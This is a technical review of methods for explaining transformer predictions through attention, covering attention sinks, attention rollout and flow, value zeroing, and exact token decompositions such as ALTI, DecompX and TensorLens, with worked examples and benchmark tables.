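The separators in BERT are *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention in many heads regardless of their meaning. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in BERT, RoBERTa, vision transformers, text-and-image models, and mixture-of-experts models. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) measures sinks by averaging the weight a token receives from its own position and all later ones, then calculating the share of heads in which that average exceeds a chosen threshold.

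The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to the head. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the spare weight goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, shows that the norm of the head's output is at most the attention-weighted average of the value vectors' norms. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a value vector with a small norm therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

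*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, on Wikipedia text, the attention weight on the first token is low in the first layers and jumps around layer 2. The length of the token's vector jumps in the same layer. The timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other, but *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism for how the first token becomes a sink, meaning a token that draws a large share of the attention. A few entries of the sink token's vector become enormous, and normalisation then shrinks the others to almost nothing. The attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was, and in sink heads the key computed from that vector lies closer to the queries than ordinary keys do.

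A sink can strongly affect a head's output without supplying any content. The norm of its contribution is correctly small when the head copies little from it, since a sink's value vector is small even though its weight is large. But suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of exactly zero. Its contribution is zero, yet masking it makes the other weights five times as large, and the head's output grows by the same factor. With a weight of 0.98, the factor is 50.

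This may also explain why changing the attention to sinks has had little effect in some tests. Clark and colleagues (2019) found that BERT's predictions hardly responded to changes in its attention to separators, and suggested that a head attends to them when its function doesn't apply. Their test used gradients, which measure the effect of small changes. When a sink holds 0.98 of a head's attention, removing a little of that weight changes the output very little in absolute terms, but removing all of it activates the head.

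Some sinks have large value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate the head's output at many positions at once, and argues that only some sinks influence the computation in this way. *Contribution Weights* (2026), whose models include Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, finds that the sink's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens. More weight on the sink therefore reduces the output's magnitude up to a point, because the two parts cancel, but past that point the magnitude grows again. For example, if the sink's value is −0.5 and the other values average 2, the output is zero when the sink has a weight of 0.8, and −0.5 when it has all the weight.

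Some newer designs are meant to remove sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists several, including replacements for the softmax, filters on its weights, and gates that scale the value vectors or the output of attention. The masking formula relies on the remaining weights being scaled up to sum to 1, so it may not apply to models that normalise in another way.

### Weights that the output does not determine

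Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output may not determine its attention weights, even if all the value vectors are known. Such weights are called *non-identifiable*. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which one can move the weights so that they still sum to 1 and give the same output. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough step keeps them positive, so the weights are non-identifiable whenever $n > d_v + 1$. In BERT-base, a head's value vectors have 64 entries before the output matrix, and its input can have hundreds of tokens.

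The three-token example has this property, with $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ free direction. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 also give 1.4, because the first two tokens have the same value.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which removes the part of a row of weights that becomes zero when multiplied by the value vectors and keeps only the part at right angles to it. On Wikipedia text, the correlation between raw and effective attention in BERT was exactly 1 for sequences shorter than 64 tokens, where there is nothing to remove, and fell as the sequences got longer. Effective attention lacked raw attention's peaks on separators in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) found the same for separators on several language-understanding tasks and recommended effective attention for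 studying transformers.

Kobayashi and colleagues noted in 2020 that effective attention depends on the length of the input. In a short sentence it equals raw attention, so a separator token with a tiny value vector keeps its large weight. The norms of the attention-weighted value vectors don't have this problem.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the proof. A head can't produce just any table of weights, because it computes the scores from queries and keys of limited length, and this limits the rank of the score matrix. Brunner and colleagues showed that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could have produced them. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggested, though still not reliably unique. (Wiegreffe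 and Pinter's first objection to the adversarial weights of Jain and Wallace was much the same.)

Effective attention is also hard to read, because its weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. In the three-token example they are 0.31, 0.31 and −0.16, a total of 0.47. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, consider this a fatal flaw in an explanation and propose *efficient attention*, which removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor their sum. In the example this gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which is easier to read. They found that ordinary attention weights and adversarial ones with the same predictions had the same efficient attention, up to numerical precision.

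They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but this fails in simple cases. For four tokens with values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection yields 0.68, 0.39, 0.11 and −0.18. These numbers sum to 1 and preserve the output of 0.06, but they aren't a probability distribution because one is negative.

Both methods have a more basic problem when used to predict effects. The part of the weights that they discard doesn't affect the present output, but it does affect the output when a token is missing. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 have the same output, the same effective attention and the same efficient attention. If the first token is masked, the output is 0.8 with the first set and 1.0 with the second.

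### Value zeroing

The methods so far all calculate a token's importance from a formula, and none of them accounts for the MLP, which holds a large share of a layer's parameters. Mohebbi and colleagues instead measure importance by removing a token's value vector. To measure how much position $i$ depends on token $j$ in a layer, they set $v_j$ to zero in every head, run the rest of the layer, and take the cosine distance between the new and old vectors at $i$. This score includes the effects of the residual connection, both normalisation steps and the MLP without linear approximations.

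Value zeroing leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. Mohebbi and colleagues chose this deliberately, because changing the token's whole input would also change the weights, and the result would describe a different attention pattern from the one they wanted to study. But this means the method removes exactly the contribution $a_j v_j$ from each head and measures the effect within the layer. A sink with a value vector of zero would therefore score zero, regardless of the effect that masking it would have.

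Value zeroing was tested on sentences in which a single word determines the correct grammatical form. There were 4,276 sentences, split equally between fine-tuning and testing. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the model has to fill in the verb, and only "pictures" shows that it should be "do" rather than "does". BERT got 96% of such choices right before fine-tuning and 99% after it, so it must have used the deciding word somehow. Value zeroing gave that word more credit than the other layer-by-layer methods based on attention did, while raw attention gave it less than random scores did.

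Two further tests used rank correlations. One measured whether a method credits the deciding word most in the layers where a separate classifier can best tell singular from plural using the vector at the verb's position. The other used blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word with a placeholder for unknown words and records how much the probability of the right verb falls. The figures are for BERT before and after fine-tuning.

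| Method | Classifier test | Blank-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norms of contributions | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Including the value vectors clearly helps. Also including the residual connection and normalisation makes the norms worse, although the sum then accounts for the layer more completely. The classifier test correlates only twelve layers, too few to conclude much from the gap between 0.52 and 0.65.

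Value zeroing has the highest correlation with blank-out, but at 0.31 it is still weak. The fixed weights may be partly responsible, since replacing a word changes the attention and value zeroing doesn't. The test also required one score per word for the whole model, so Mohebbi and colleagues combined the layers with attention rollout. Modarressi and colleagues criticise both this step and the blank-out measure as too crude, so the low correlation can't be attributed to the fixed weights, rollout or blank-out alone. Mohebbi and colleagues tested only models that read in both directions, and only on text. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later also applied value zeroing to GPT-2, on texts with several words that each reveal the answer.

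## Attention rollout and attention flow across layers

People who read a heat map want to know which tokens the model uses, but the single-layer methods measure how much a position takes from other positions. Each position corresponds to a single token only in the first layer. By the upper layers, each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 10 doesn't show that the model is using token 5.

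Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input. *Attention rollout* multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. *Attention flow* treats them as a network of pipes and calculates how much could pass through it. Both methods need only the attention weights from one run of the model. Researchers still use rollout as a baseline in 2026.

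### Multiplying the attention matrices

Rollout is easiest to derive for a very simple transformer. It has one head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation, and its value vectors are just copies of the vectors at each position. Let $X_l$ be a matrix with one row per position, holding the vectors that enter layer $l$, and let $W_l$ be the layer's attention matrix. The layer adds a weighted average of the vectors to the residual stream:

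$$X_{l+1} = X_l + W_l X_l = (W_l + I)\,X_l$$

Each row of $W_l + I$ sums to 2. Abnar and Zuidema halve it so that the rows sum to 1 again, and multiply the results across all $L$ layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

In a model with several heads, $W_l$ is the average of their attention matrices. Row $i$ of $R$ gives one weight per input token for position $i$ at the top of the model. Each weight is a sum over all paths from the token to that position, and the weight of a path is the product of the entries of $A_l$ along it.

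Take two tokens and two layers with these attention matrices:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the residual term and multiplying gives

$$R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}$$

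At the first position, layer 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on the second position, but rollout gives the second token only 0.38. This is because half of the new vector is the position's old vector, which is mostly the first token, and the vector at the second position also contains some of the first token. Without the residual term, the first row of the product $W_2 W_1$ is 0.48 and 0.52, so the second token gets more weight than the first.

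For the simple transformer, rollout is exact. The output at the first position is 2.48 times the first token's vector plus 1.52 times the second's, which is four times the rollout row. But if the value vector at the second position is zero in both layers and the attention weights stay the same, the first position receives nothing from the second, and its output is 2.16 times the first token's vector. Rollout still gives 0.62 and 0.38, because its formula doesn't include the value vectors.

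### Attention as a network of pipes

Attention flow uses the same matrices $A_l$ but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe between two positions in neighbouring layers. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position in the top layer, which is the most that can pass through the network without exceeding any pipe's capacity or losing anything at a junction.

A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token can reach the first position at the top by staying where it is, which allows $\min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6$, or through the second position, which allows $\min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2$. Its flow is therefore 0.8. The second token's flow is $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. The flows don't sum to 1 because each is maximized separately. Dividing them by their total gives 0.62 and 0.38, which match rollout to two decimals by coincidence. In deeper networks,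 several paths share the same pipe, so we can't just add their capacities and need an algorithm to find the largest total flow.

Rollout and flow differ most on long paths. A path through three edges of 0.5 has a weight of 0.125 in rollout but can carry 0.5 in flow. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow tends to give similar scores to a set of tokens, while rollout is more selective.

Flow is also much slower. Abnar and Zuidema give a running time proportional to $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. (The rollout figure fits computing a single row of $R$. Multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps per layer.) Doubling the length of a text makes flow take up to 16 times as long. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests merging neighbouring layers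 or grouping tokens when the computation takes too long, though this loses some detail.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, made a theoretical case for flow based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average rise in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. It is the only way to divide the whole payoff that gives nothing to players who never change it, gives equal shares to players with identical effects, and adds each player's shares when two games are added together. Many researchers think a fair explanation should have these properties.

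The claim requires that the players all come from the same layer, for example the input tokens, that a group's payoff be the total flow through its members, and that the flow be computed once for the whole network, not again for every group. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that positions in the same layer have no connections to one another, so blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each player then adds the same amount to every group, and this amount is its Shapley value. They also argue that raw attention weights, rollout scores and leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values except in degenerate cases.

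Metzger and colleagues found a mistake in the argument. Two tokens with no connection between them can still share limited capacity in a higher layer. In their counterexample, a position attends to each of two tokens with a weight of 0.5, but the next layer attends to that position with a weight of only 0.5. Either token alone can supply all the flow that gets through, so adding the other doesn't increase it. The tokens play identical roles and should each get a Shapley value of 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign 0.5 to one and nothing to the other, since the total is the same.

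Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values, though they concede this is trivially true. In the counterexample, each token gets 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice what the network can carry.

Requiring the flow to be computed only once has a similar effect. If each player's flow stays fixed no matter which other players are present, a group's payoff is the sum of its members' flows. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game defined this way, so rollout scores for the input tokens would also qualify.

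The payoff is the flow through a graph of attention weights, not the model's prediction, and this matters more for faithfulness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff. They take it to reflect the model's confidence, but not whether the model is correct, and they don't test whether it reflects confidence. In the two-token example, setting the second position's value vectors to zero leaves every flow unchanged, even though the second token then contributes nothing to the output at the first position.

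### What the attention matrices leave out

Both methods weight all heads in a layer equally, even if one writes a large vector into the residual stream and another writes almost nothing. In tasks like indirect object identification, however, a handful of GPT-2's 144 heads produce much of the model's behaviour. Multiplying the averages also gives equal weight to every combination of heads across layers, whether or not the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. Metzger and colleagues apply flow to single heads as well, but warn that each head can read the combined output of all the heads in the layer below, so tracing one head number up through the layers may not show a path that information actually takes.

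Rollout always gives the residual connection a weight of one half. Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions supplied 18.8% of a position's new vector in BERT-base, which suggests that the attention term should get much less than half in that model. In the two-token example, reducing attention's share to one fifth changes the first row of the rollout from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.82 and 0.18. A fixed share also can't reflect differences between layers or between tokens.

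Rollout leaves out the MLPs, as if everything passed through them unchanged, but they can strengthen, weaken or transform what attention has brought in. Several later methods still multiply matrices across layers but replace the raw attention weights with better estimates of how much each position contributes to each layer's output.

Rollout and flow scores are never negative, so, like raw attention weights, they can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. One of Abnar and Zuidema's test sentences has the singular subject "article" and, just before the missing verb, the plural noun "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, but both methods gave high scores to both nouns, even though "systems" is evidence for a plural verb.

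Rollout also produces the same map for an image whether the class being explained is "cat" or "dog", because the calculation stops before the classifier. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that many methods for explaining image models have this weakness in practice, even when an image contains several objects, and proposes a method that gives each class its own map.

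In left-to-right language models, rollout is also biased towards early tokens. Suppose there are three tokens and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. After six layers, the rollout row for the last position is 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. After twelve layers, the first token's weight is 0.94. Its weight grows even though attention is uniform, because the first position can attend only to itself, while later positions mix in a little more of the first token at every layer.

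This would be correct for the simple transformer, but in real language models the first token is usually an attention sink with a value vector close to zero, so rollout gives the most credit to a token that adds very little. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without causal masking, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using rollout or flow on other models. Metzger and colleagues designed such a correction for flow, so that a token's score doesn't depend on its position when all the capacities are equal.

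### The verb-number test and its successors

Abnar and Zuidema's main experiment used a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads and vectors of length 128. They trained it to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, "key" should decide the answer. The model predicted 96% of cases correctly. It made its prediction from a special classification token, so the explanations are the attention, rollout and flow scores for that token's position.

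They measured each token's effect on the probability of the correct answer with blank-out, the form of leave-one-out also used to test value zeroing. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between these effects and the scores at each layer, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
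| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69, almost the same as the best rollout or flow score. First-layer attention needs no multiplication because the positions haven't mixed yet. In this test, rollout mostly improves on raw attention from the later layers, where the weights were nearly uniform. Results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout at the last layer and 0.39 for raw attention.

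In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which raises the classification token's own score and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column must therefore come from a change in that token's rank. The boost to its score shrinks with depth, because the path that stays at its position through all six residual connections has a weight of only $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$. Some of rollout's improvement from layer to layer may just be the classification token moving back down the ranking.

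The comparison with input gradients gave similar results, with last-layer correlations of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The correlation for raw attention in the first layer was 0.53.

Results on larger models were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 movie-review sentences. They compared the scores only with input gradients, so this test doesn't measure the effect of removing words. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported that rollout's correlation with leave-one-out in BERT was only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDb. However, the formula they print for rollout lacks the residual term.

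The verb-number task was favourable to rollout because the model was small, a single word normally decides the answer, and the classifier chooses between only two classes. It seems reasonable to trust the 0.71 for similar models, but not much beyond them.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, provide some evidence about causal masking by testing transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They perturbed the genes in order of their scores, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and tracked the logit of the predicted type. The gap between the two curves should be large for a faithful ranking and about zero for a random one.

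Rollout's gap was 0.017 for Pythia-410M and −0.002 for Gemma2-2B, two causal language models adapted to this task. These gaps were no better than those for random order (0.013 and 0.005). For scGPT, an encoder-only model, rollout's gap was 0.885, clearly better than random order (−0.008) but far below the gap of about 5 for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the prediction's score backwards through the network.

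The failure on the causal models fits Abnar and Zuidema's warning, but a bias towards early tokens may not fully explain it. These models receive the genes from most to least active, and the early genes mattered most according to relevance propagation. A ranking that only favoured early tokens should therefore have done better than random. The models also differ from scGPT in how they represent genes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

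### Wafer maps and photographs of products

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested rollout on ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 3 heads per layer. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They have no causal masking, so the bias towards early tokens doesn't arise.

One dataset, WM-811K, contains maps of semiconductor wafers that show which chips passed and which failed. The model has to assign each map to one of nine classes, eight of which are defect patterns. The other dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of objects and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors, which the model has to classify as good or defective.

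Jia and colleagues ran a deletion test on each image, setting pixels to zero and averaging the probability of the original prediction as they went. A lower average is better. They compared rollout with the last layer's attention weights and with RISE, which runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the model's confidence is high. On the wafer maps they also tested a random deletion order and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map designed for convolutional networks.

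| Order of removal, ViT-Tiny | WM-811K | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not tested |

The wafer results for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over three training runs. The others come from a single run, in which rollout scored 0.221.

Rollout did better than last-layer attention on both datasets, so combining the layers helped. On the wafer maps it was also much better than random order. MVTec AD has no random baseline, so it is hard to say whether 0.770 is good. RISE beat rollout on both datasets, but it needs 4,000 runs of the model per image, while rollout needs one. The test also favors RISE, because RISE builds its scores by setting parts of the image to zero, which is how the test removes them.

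Rollout's rank against the explanations of other networks did reverse between the datasets. Jia and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a grid-like map of the image, and explained all three with Grad-CAM. On the wafer maps, those explanations scored between 0.432 and 0.525, so rollout on ViT-Tiny was the best of the four pairings of network and explanation method. On MVTec AD, they scored between 0.413 and 0.671, and rollout was the worst.

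Jia and colleagues think training is the more likely reason. The wafer models were trained from scratch on simple patterns, whereas the MVTec models had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. ViT-Tiny's attention may still partly reflect that earlier training rather than the features it uses to spot defects. It was also less accurate than the other networks on MVTec AD (87% against 92% to 94%, averaged over the two classes). The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations, and the MVTec results come from one training run and 200 images.

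The method of removing pixels may also be responsible. When Jia and colleagues blurred the wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks did best, at 0.559. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the model to recognise. Zero is a natural replacement on a wafer map because it is the background value. In a photograph, a patch of zeros could itself look like damage, and a model trained to find defects might keep classifying the image as defective whichever pixels are removed first. Jia and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It would help explain why the probability barely fell for the two convolutional networks under RISE (0.886 and 0.938), but not why Grad-CAM reached 0.413 on one of them.

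MVTec AD also includes masks that mark the defects. Rollout's maps overlapped with these masks more than any of the Grad-CAM maps did (0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141, where 1 is a perfect match). An inspector looking at the heat maps would probably have preferred rollout, although it had the worst deletion score of the four.

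## Splitting the whole model's output into token contributions

Methods published since 2022 have gradually added the parts of the model that rollout leaves out. The most complete of them split a logit into input-token contributions that sum exactly to it. But all of them hold the attention weights fixed, and those that include the MLPs also have to hold something in the MLPs fixed.

### Better matrices for rollout

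The smallest repair to rollout keeps multiplying the layers' matrices but changes their entries. In *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), the entry for positions $i$ and $j$ is the length of what $j$ adds to the vector at $i$, counting the residual connection and both of the layer's normalisation steps. GlobEnc leaves out the MLP's own output because the MLP isn't linear.

They compared the scores with gradient times input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a token's embedding, scaled by the embedding. With BERT-base on SST-2, the two-class version of the SST movie-review sentences, ordinary rollout had a rank correlation of −0.24 with these gradient scores. Replacing the attention weights with norms, which adds only the value vectors, raised the correlation to 0.48 with the residual connection still fixed at one half. Using the measured size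 of the residual connection gave 0.73, and adding both normalisation steps gave 0.77.

Including only the first normalisation step gave −0.21. Modarressi and colleagues found that each of the two steps has a few very large learned weights, and that the two sets counteract each other, so they suspect that including only one distorts the lengths. This may also be why norms did worse in the value-zeroing tests once they included the residual connection and normalisation, since those norms covered only the first normalisation step.

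All of these figures compare one explanation with another. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, removed tokens instead. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), also multiplies matrices across layers, but it scores a contribution by how close it lies to the attention block's output. If $t_{ij}$ is the contribution of position $j$ and $y_i$ is the output, the score is

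$$c_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and each row is scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose three tokens contribute $(5, 0)$, $(-4, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, so the output is $(2, 2)$. Measured by length, the first two contributions matter most, although they nearly cancel. ALTI assigns zero to the first two tokens and all of the contribution to the third. That reasonably describes what the output consists of, but removing the first token alone would change the output to $(-3, 2)$, even with the attention weights fixed.

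ALTI did well in practice. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for BERT (higher is better). In the agreement task, the model predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Norms with residual and first normalisation | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Best gradient method | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
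| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of ALTI's lead over the norms comes from accounting for direction. It still scores 0.300 on SST-2 with Euclidean distance in place of absolute values. Ferrando and colleagues also tried adding the second normalisation step to ALTI and found almost no difference, so GlobEnc's sensitivity to that step looks like a weakness of measuring by length. ALTI still omits the MLPs and the classifier, and it doesn't show which class a token supports.

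### One vector per token

Multiplying the layers' matrices loses information even when each matrix is accurate, because each entry reduces a whole vector to one number. Suppose that after the first layer a position holds $(1, 0)$ from token A and $(0, 1)$ from token B. Both vectors have length 1, so the matrix assigns half the credit to each token. If a head in the second layer reads only the second coordinate, everything it copies comes from B, but the matrix product still assigns half the credit to A.

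DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published the year after GlobEnc, avoids this by never multiplying the matrices. At every position it keeps a list of vectors, one per input token, that add up to the position's actual vector: $x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$. Before the first layer, the list at position $i$ holds token $i$'s embedding and zeros for all the other tokens. Each operation in the model then acts on the vectors in the list separately. For the results to add up, every operation has to be linear, and three quantities from the original run become constants to make it so:

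$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attention:} \quad & \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\; x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W^h \\
\text{normalisation:} \quad & \frac{z_k - \mu(z_k)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma \\
\text{MLP activation:} \quad & \frac{\phi(u)}{u}\; u_k
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, the attention weights $a^h_{ij}$ of each head $h$ are treated as constants, and $W^h$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. In the second, $z_k$ is token $k$'s part of the vector $z$. Subtracting the mean is already linear, and the divisor $\sigma(z)$ is kept at its value for the full vector. In the third, $\phi$ is the MLP's nonlinear function, applied to each entry $u$ separately. Since $\phi(u) = \frac{\phi(u)}{u} \cdot u$, we can hold the ratio constant and split only the factor $u$ among the tokens.

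The ratio can be misleading about how much a token affects the output. ReLU, for example, is an activation function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the inputs from two tokens are 3 and −2, their total is 1, the ratio is 1 and the contributions are 3 and −2. But removing the first token lowers the output by only 1, because ReLU turns the remaining −2 into 0. If the inputs are 2 and −3, the output and the ratio are both 0, so both contributions are 0, even though removing the second token would raise the output to 2.

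The learned biases don't belong to any token, so DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's vector. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible. Without this division, the contributions don't sum to the logit, and special tokens such as separators get too much weight.

Passing the vectors through the classifier with the same steps gives one signed number per token for each class, and the numbers for a class add up to its logit. GlobEnc and ALTI, like rollout, give only one unsigned map per text.

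Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, freeze the same three quantities and write the entire model as one matrix. They join the vectors at all positions into a single long vector, so that every operation becomes a large matrix acting on it. For a layer of the type BERT uses, the product is

$$T = N_2\,(M + I)\,N_1\,(A + I)$$

where $A$ is attention, $M$ the MLP, $N_1$ and $N_2$ the two normalisation steps and $I$ the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one linear operator for the whole transformer. It is a product of matrices, like rollout, but it keeps every entry of every vector. For BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens, it has about 9.7 billion entries.

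Atad and colleagues usually need only the part that leads to one output position. To get it, they run the model with the recorded constants in place and differentiate this altered model. Each input token then has a square block of numbers, which can be reduced to a single score in several ways. One is to take the block's norm. Another is to multiply the block by the token's embedding on one side and the model's final vector on the other. A third replaces the final vector with the unembedding vector of a chosen word or class, and those scores sum to the logit apart from biases. Multiplying a block by its token's embedding gives the vector that DecompX would assign to that token, excluding bias shares, because both methods hold the same things fixed.

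### Heads and routes

Direct logit attribution stops one step before the output and freezes much less. It takes the output $o_c$ of each component (head, MLP or embedding) as given and writes the logit of a word $w$ as

$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c o_c \cdot \tilde u_w + \text{constant}$$

Here $\tilde u_w$ is the word's unembedding vector with the linear parts of the final normalisation folded in. Only the divisor $\sigma$ is frozen, but freezing it can hide a component's effect on the logit. Suppose one component writes $(3, 0)$, another writes $(0, 4)$, the model uses RMSNorm and the logit is the first entry of the normalised vector. The logit is 0.85, all of it from the first component. Removing the second component, whose contribution is zero, raises the logit to 1.41 because the divisor shrinks.

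The method assigns a contribution to each component, not each token. One can divide a single head's contribution by source position, using the head's attention weights, but the vector at each position is already a mixture of tokens. The method also counts only what a component writes directly to the output, so it assigns little contribution to the S-Inhibition heads in the indirect object identification task. Ablating a head with a large direct contribution can also have little effect, because later components may compensate.

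In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace a prediction back through the network. They start at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction, score each vector added there with ALTI's measure, and keep those above a threshold. They then repeat this step at each position they reach. They split attention by head and source position but keep each MLP's output whole, so they don't need the activation ratio. They describe the attention weights as "prediction-specific constants".

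On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included several heads that appeared on almost every prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names, which suggests their function isn't specific to the task.

A second task shows how much the comparison prompt matters. The model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier patching work had compared such prompts with ones whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found nearly the same heads active on both kinds of prompt, which makes sense because the model still has to find a number above 01. When the first year ended in 00, the task-specific heads became less important.

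Tracing routes needs only one run of the model and took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. But finding the same heads doesn't show that the edge scores predict effects. A route can include an S-Inhibition head because the head writes into the residual stream at the final position. The score then measures how much of the residual stream vector the head supplied, not its influence on the Name Movers' attention weights.

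### Exact at one input

A decomposition that adds up exactly is easy to get. For any function $f$ and any nonzero $x$, $f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{x} \cdot x$, so every function is "linear" in this sense if the first factor may depend on the input. Faithfulness depends on how closely the product still matches $f$ when the input changes and the first factor is held fixed.

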